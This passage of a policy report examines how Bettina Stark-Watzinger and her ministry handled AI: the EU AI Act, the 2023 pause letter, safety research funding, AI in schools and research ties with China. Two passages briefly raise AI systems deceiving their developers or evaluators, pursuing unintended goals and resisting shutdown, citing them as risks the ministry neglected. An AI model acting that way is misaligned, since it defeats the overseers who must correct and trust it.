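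The law did not follow her ministry's position on foundation models. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) to train it. The developer must then also test the model for dangerous weaknesses, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

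Brandenburg had objected to this kind of threshold, and his objection had some merit, because few models exceeded it when the negotiators chose it and leading developers' models now routinely do. But the law allows the Commission to change the figure and to classify a model below it as a systemic risk if its abilities justify it. The threshold also protects small developers, because the most expensive duties do not apply to them automatically. Aleph Alpha's 2023 models were far below it.

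Self-regulation survived in the AI Act in a weaker form. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Aleph Alpha, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. Under the three-country proposal, a refusal like Meta's would have been hard to punish at first. Meta now has the same legal duties as the companies that signed, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

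The AI Act makes several concessions to small companies. Each member state must set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies can develop and test AI before they sell it. Small companies have priority and generally pay nothing. The sandboxes are similar to the experimental spaces in the FDP's resolution of January 2023. The Act also sets lower maximum fines for small companies.

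### The dispute after she left office

Stark-Watzinger called the AI Act an important success in January 2024, but the FDP did not stay content with the compromise. Aussiedlerbote's *Wissing* reports that when the law entered into force in August 2024, Wissing called it important but said he would have liked more innovation-friendly rules. The FDP's *Deutschland droht den Anschluss zu verlieren* (2025) reports that in February 2025, with the party out of government, its parliamentary leader Christian Dürr demanded that the act go back to the "assembly hall" because it slowed things down in the wrong place.

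Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and adopt national rules for the AI Act, but Germany missed the deadline because its coalition had ended early, according to the Science Media Center Germany's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*. The Bundestag passed the implementing law on 12 June 2026. The internet industry association eco (2026) welcomed Germany's decision to add no requirements of its own, but objected that the Federal Network Agency's coordination centre cannot give instructions to other authorities. Companies may therefore still get different answers from different supervisors, which is the kind of bureaucracy Stark-Watzinger had wanted to avoid.

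The current government uses language close to hers. When digital minister Karsten Wildberger presented the bill in March, he asked for "smart regulation" that enables innovation and does not choke it, and said that well-made EU rules could give Germany an advantage.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act through the "digital omnibus" on AI, part of a wider programme to reduce regulatory burdens. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission wanted to delay them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and education, and until August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

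Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026. It postpones some duties, removes overlapping rules for machinery and keeps the law's main provisions and risk-based approach, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles (2026). It also bans "nudifier" apps, which create fake nude images of real people, and the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material. Bitkom (2026) welcomed the later deadlines and the end of duplicate testing and documentation, but said the deal fell short of what was possible and necessary. Parliament dealt with the text at first reading in its session of 15 to 18 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Vorschlag für eine VERORDNUNG DES EUROPÄISCHEN PARLAMENTS UND DES RATES* (2026).

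The negotiators delayed the high-risk requirements because the standards that were supposed to tell companies how to meet them were not ready in time. This supports one part of chapter 4.3, where the BMBF warned in 2023 that nobody can follow such requirements without technical solutions and standards. But the negotiators kept the requirements, so they evidently still believe that companies can meet them once the standards exist.

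## Which dangers of AI did she take seriously, and what did she do about them?

Stark-Watzinger was mainly concerned about people using AI to do harm, such as by spreading false news or monitoring a population. She said little about developers losing control of a very capable system, and her ministry warned against letting such scenarios guide policy. In schools, she worried more that Germany would be too timid than that chatbots would do harm. Her sharpest warnings were about China, and they covered other technologies as well as AI.

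### The call for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. *Tech Experts Are Calling for an AI Moratorium* (Spies, 2023) quotes the letter's proposal that labs and independent experts use the pause to agree on shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superhuman AI for more than twenty years, thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt.

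The BMBF cited all three in the AI Action Plan. It took them as signs that fear of uncontrolled AI had grown, and noted that demands ranged from voluntary self-regulation to a moratorium or a complete ban. It wanted the debate about risks to be scientific and empirical, and wrote that Germany must not be led by "extreme or doomsday scenarios". It preferred that researchers identify and assess concrete risks case by case. It did not explain why it thought the scenarios were mistaken.

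The ministry used the same argument against slowing down as it did for technological sovereignty, that those who mainly slow AI down lose both its benefits and the power to shape it. This is a good argument against stopping alone, but the signatories had asked every lab to stop at once so that nobody would fall behind by being careful. No German company had a model as powerful as GPT-4, so the pause would have held back American companies and hardly affected German developers.

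Holger Hoos, a supporter of the pause, held the kind of post the ministry was funding. He is a Humboldt Professor for AI at RWTH Aachen University, according to the speaker list in the Science Media Center's *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023). In the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI now*, he said that researchers should use the break to understand the weaknesses of current systems and work out which rules would reduce the risks. He thought it unrealistic to pause development for much longer than six months, and he valued the public debate the call had started.

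Urs Gasser, a professor at the Technical University of Munich, made a better case against the pause than the ministry did. He told TUM (2023) that nobody could enforce a moratorium worldwide and that a break in training would not make AI safer, and he called for comprehensive risk management instead. But he agreed with the signatories that probably nobody knows how to train extremely powerful systems so that they are always reliable, honest and harmless. If he was right, the people the ministry associated with doomsday scenarios had identified a real gap in knowledge, which a research ministry was well placed to help close.

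Stark-Watzinger is not known to have commented on the pause. The closest she came was in her foreword to the plan, where she wrote that extreme positions regularly get the most attention, with AI described as either a cure-all or a risk to humanity. She did not say how likely she thought either was.

### The dangers she called real

She was more specific in her Brussels keynote of January 2024. According to the FDP, she said that AI ranked second on the World Economic Forum's list of risks, behind extreme weather, but still called it a "huge, historic opportunity". The Forum's survey had ranked only AI-generated misinformation second, not AI as a whole. She said that the dangers of AI as a "booster" for false news, surveillance and cybercrime were real and needed careful steering, and that Europe should build the best and safest AI.

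The word "booster" fits all three dangers, because people were already lying, spying and stealing online before they had AI. In each case someone intends the harm, so the state can respond with criminal law, limits on its own powers and better computer security. Her list left out the problem at the centre of the debate about catastrophic risk, which is that an AI system could deceive its developers or pursue a goal they never meant to give it, and so do damage that no human intended.

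She raised surveillance more often than any other danger. She spoke about it in two interviews about China in 2023 as well as in Brussels, and her ministry rejected AI-driven state surveillance in the Action Plan.

The ministry listed more dangers than she did, including filter bubbles and the abuse of microtargeting, which means tailoring political messages to small groups of voters. It also worried that a few companies and governments were steering the development of AI, and that subjects such as health, energy use and the social effects of AI could fall behind as research moved into private companies. It planned an international symposium on AI in digital democracy and a project on what people expect of trustworthy AI. These might improve the debate, but they could do little directly against a flood of false news.

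### Safety research under other names

The BMBF did fund work that many people would call AI safety research, although it rarely used the term. It wrote that researchers had to make AI safer, more transparent and more reliable. Large models, it noted, make things up, reproduce biases, handle logic and causality badly, and leave their users without knowledge of what they have learned. It promised money for three subjects in particular:

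- explainability, which means finding out why a system produced a certain result;
- robustness, which means that a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or someone has tampered with them;
- the quality of the data from which AI systems learn.

Her response to these dangers also included the programme for flexible, resilient and efficient machine learning. For computer security, the ministry planned a funding programme on secure AI and a test environment where researchers could examine how generative AI helps attackers and defenders. The ministry was already using AI to detect attacks on its own network, according to the Deutscher Bundestag.

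The ministry set aside little money for AI security. Its budget line for communication systems and IT security funded no AI projects in 2022 or 2023. For 2024, the ministry planned about €2.4 million for new AI projects under that line, half a per cent of its planned AI budget. Other budget lines could also fund work on robustness and explainability, so this figure doesn't cover all its safety spending, but the ministry published no total.

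These concerns overlapped considerably with those of the pause's supporters, who had also asked developers in their letter to make existing systems more transparent and robust. A method that explains why a model rejected a job applicant may one day help show that a model is deceiving its testers. But the plan contained no project to test whether advanced models could help someone build a weapon, mislead their evaluators or resist being switched off. The ministry treated safety mainly as a quality that makes a product trustworthy, and a developer can improve that quality without examining what the most capable systems might do.

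### Who went to Bletchley Park

The British government put the gravest risks of the most capable systems on the agenda of its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Digital ministers from 28 countries attended the first day. Germany sent Wissing, and on the second day Habeck took Scholz's place among the heads of government, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023). The government did not include Stark-Watzinger among the representatives it listed for the Bundestag's digital committee.

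Her reserve about catastrophic scenarios was common in the coalition. Benjamin Brake, a department head in Wissing's ministry, told the committee that the Germans had worked hard before the summit to get the opportunities of AI on the agenda, and that the digital ministers held a session on them, in which the Germans stressed health. Habeck also wanted the leaders' summary to mention opportunities at the start. Anna Christmann, speaking for the economy ministry, thought the focus on the most advanced AI was important because more was still to come, but said governments also had to watch the effects of current models closely.

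Barbara Benkstein of the far-right AfD asked whether Germany planned an AI safety institute like those announced in Britain and the United States. Daniela Kluckert, a parliamentary state secretary in the digital ministry, said it did not. Germany's contribution to the science was to nominate Antonio Krüger of the DFKI for the summit's new expert panel, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Stark-Watzinger's ministry funded six AI competence centres and could have asked one to test advanced models, but the Action Plan did not give any of them that task.

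### Chatbots in the classroom

In August 2023, Stark-Watzinger appeared on the German federal government's podcast with the futurist Matthias Horx, who called generative AI both a big problem and a solution for schools. He asked whether pupils would now leave all their homework to it, and how anyone could prevent that. She did not address the homework question. When the host asked whether she worried about harm to education, she said that digital technology was no cure-all and that people do not learn through digital tools alone. She cited the education researcher John Hattie, who has combined the results of many studies, for the finding that the teacher is the most important factor in learning. She said that intelligent digital tools could support teachers and that schools had to find the balance.

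In the Action Plan, the BMBF likewise said that schools should use AI where it improves teaching or learning at low risk, and that educational aims should come before technical ones. Few would disagree, but the principle is hard to apply. The same chatbot can help a pupil by explaining a grammar mistake or write the whole essay, and a teacher often cannot tell which it did. Researchers have to study pupils in classrooms to find out when they learn more with AI and when they learn less.

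The ministry itself wrote that only a few studies on AI in education existed, and it named education as one field where it was promoting research into concrete risks. But when the opposition asked how much money was available in 2024 for new grants for education research on AI, the government answered that it planned none. Projects from two earlier funding programmes touched on the subject, including work on the growing use of data in schools. The ministry's fact sheets for schools were to cover topics on which researchers already had enough reliable findings. In late 2023 these could hardly include the long-term effects of ChatGPT, which was less than a year old.

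Stark-Watzinger also saw hesitation as a danger. In May 2023 she told the news site t-online that Germany was slow in digital education because it was slow at innovation in general and often too fearful, which she called "German Angst". In the FDP's *STARK-WATZINGER-Interview* (2023), she also said that bureaucracy and data protection often slow things down, and that data protection matters but must not prevent innovation. When the podcast's host used the phrase "German Angst" in August, Horx was more cautious, saying that fear can paralyse people but can also be an instinct that something is not quite right.

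She planned to support schools mainly through a second DigitalPakt, a joint programme in which the federal government helps the states equip schools. The first had paid mostly for devices and networks, though it also supported AI-based learning systems. She said schools also needed teaching concepts, trained teachers and less paperwork. The constitution did not allow her to pay school staff, so she saw two options: a new legal division of tasks, or packages to which the federal government and the states would each contribute different parts. Verena Pausder, an entrepreneur who campaigns for digital education, asked when the programme would come and how large it would be, but Stark-Watzinger gave neither a date nor a sum. The first DigitalPakt expired in May 2024 without a successor, and the federal government and the states agreed on the outline of a second only after she had left office.

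In another interview, published by the FDP, she pointed to AI4Schools, a project of the Fraunhofer research institutes that runs theme days on AI for pupils and teachers. She also said more uniformity between the states would help schools make better use of AI.

She was fairly calm about AI's effect on jobs. She said in the podcast that AI could now take over complex work as well as routine tasks, and that this could free people for more creative or demanding work in a country short of skilled labour. She expected people to need retraining throughout their lives and wanted schools to prepare them for change.

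### AI in the laboratory and "fake science"

The BMBF wanted AI to become a standard tool for researchers. The Action Plan describes AI that helps to form hypotheses, search the literature, run whole experiments and even review other scientists' papers. But the ministry also asked who counts as the author of a text written with AI, how universities should train researchers, and what to do about dual-use research, which serves both civilian and military purposes. It warned of an enormous growth in "fake science", nonsensical papers that look scientific and appear in academic journals.

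The plan has no measure aimed directly at fake papers. The closest is support for the Science Media Center, which helps journalists report on research and was to receive better technology. This might keep some bad studies out of the newspapers, but journals would already have published them. Several of the ministry's other measures would spread the use of AI in science, so the ministry was promoting AI faster than it was promoting safeguards.

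### Research that could reach the Chinese military

Stark-Watzinger visited Taiwan in March 2023, which angered the Chinese government. In a t-online interview that May, she described China as an important trading partner that was increasingly becoming a rival, and said Germany must not be naive about it. She said states can use technologies such as AI for military purposes or against German values, and that AI can serve to control a population. Asked whether she was advising German companies against working with China on AI, she did not answer yes or no, but recommended her ministry's approach of concentrating on projects that benefit Germany and Europe and limiting the risks. She added that she did not use TikTok, because in other countries such apps allow a kind of control that German law forbids.

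On 13 July the government adopted its first comprehensive China strategy. In it, the government asked researchers to check existing and planned cooperation for security risks and to look for partners elsewhere, preferably in countries with similar values, according to WIKOOP-INFRA (2023). Later that month Stark-Watzinger warned of an increased risk of espionage from students on full Chinese state scholarships, called for a review of exchange practices and praised the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg for no longer accepting such students, as AFP's *Germany warns of spying 'risks' with some China students* (2023) reported. Her warning was based on who pays for a student's stay and applied to every subject.

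In an August article in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, she urged universities and research institutions to "review previous practices and question existing ways of thinking" in their work with China. She wrote that the Chinese government openly aims to turn the results of civilian research into military applications and to dominate critical technologies. In the passages that Table.Media's *German minister urges the scientific community to be more vigilant* (2023) quotes, she did not single out AI.

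She went further in October, in a joint interview with the Dutch education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, for Welt. She said the Communist Party could be hiding behind every Chinese researcher. According to the FDP's *STARK-WATZINGER-Interview* (2023), she wanted universities to review their existing partnerships, especially those involving recipients of scholarships from the China Scholarship Council, a state body. She still favoured cooperation on problems such as climate change. She mentioned AI only once, giving its use in facial recognition as an example of a field that touches on human rights. Dijkgraaf said more broadly that AI and biotechnology can, but need not, affect human rights or involve weapons parts.

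Dijkgraaf was preparing a law to screen students and researchers from outside Europe. Officials would look at a person's background, field of research and place of work, and the procedure would formally treat all countries alike. Stark-Watzinger did not commit herself when asked whether this was a model for Germany. She pointed out that the constitution protects academic freedom, that export controls already apply to science, and that universities were becoming more careful on their own. Her ministry would offer guidance and work out any further steps with the scientific community.

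Scientists objected to her tone and wanted the government to build up expertise on China instead of resorting to populism, according to Table.Media's *Stark-Watzinger places Chinese researchers under suspicion* (2023). The article also describes the introduction of screening in Germany as unlikely. Her sentence about every Chinese researcher was much broader than her proposals. There is a clear reason to review state scholarships, since the holders may have obligations to the state that pays them. But nationality alone is a poor guide to what a person will do, and general suspicion can drive away the foreign talent that her Action Plan was meant to attract.

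After her August article, universities objected that they did not have enough money to make cooperation more secure, Table.Media reported. To check a partnership properly, a university needs people who understand export law, Chinese institutions and the research itself. In the Welt interview she spoke of "offers" to universities but named no sum.

AI makes such checks especially difficult. The same image-recognition method can find faulty parts in a factory or pick out demonstrators in a crowd, and researchers publish many of their methods. Screening people can protect unpublished data, code and company systems, but not published methods. Her interviewer mentioned that German security agencies had seen Chinese doctoral students gain access to companies' IT systems through joint projects. Stark-Watzinger replied that companies were free to decide but needed to be more aware of the risks.

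In January 2024 the German Academic Exchange Service, DAAD (2024), advised universities to clarify their own interests, insist on reciprocity and weigh the risks while keeping access to outstanding Chinese research. This advice was close to Stark-Watzinger's aim of reducing risks without cutting ties. It also left the decision about each project to the universities, which had just said they could not afford the checks.
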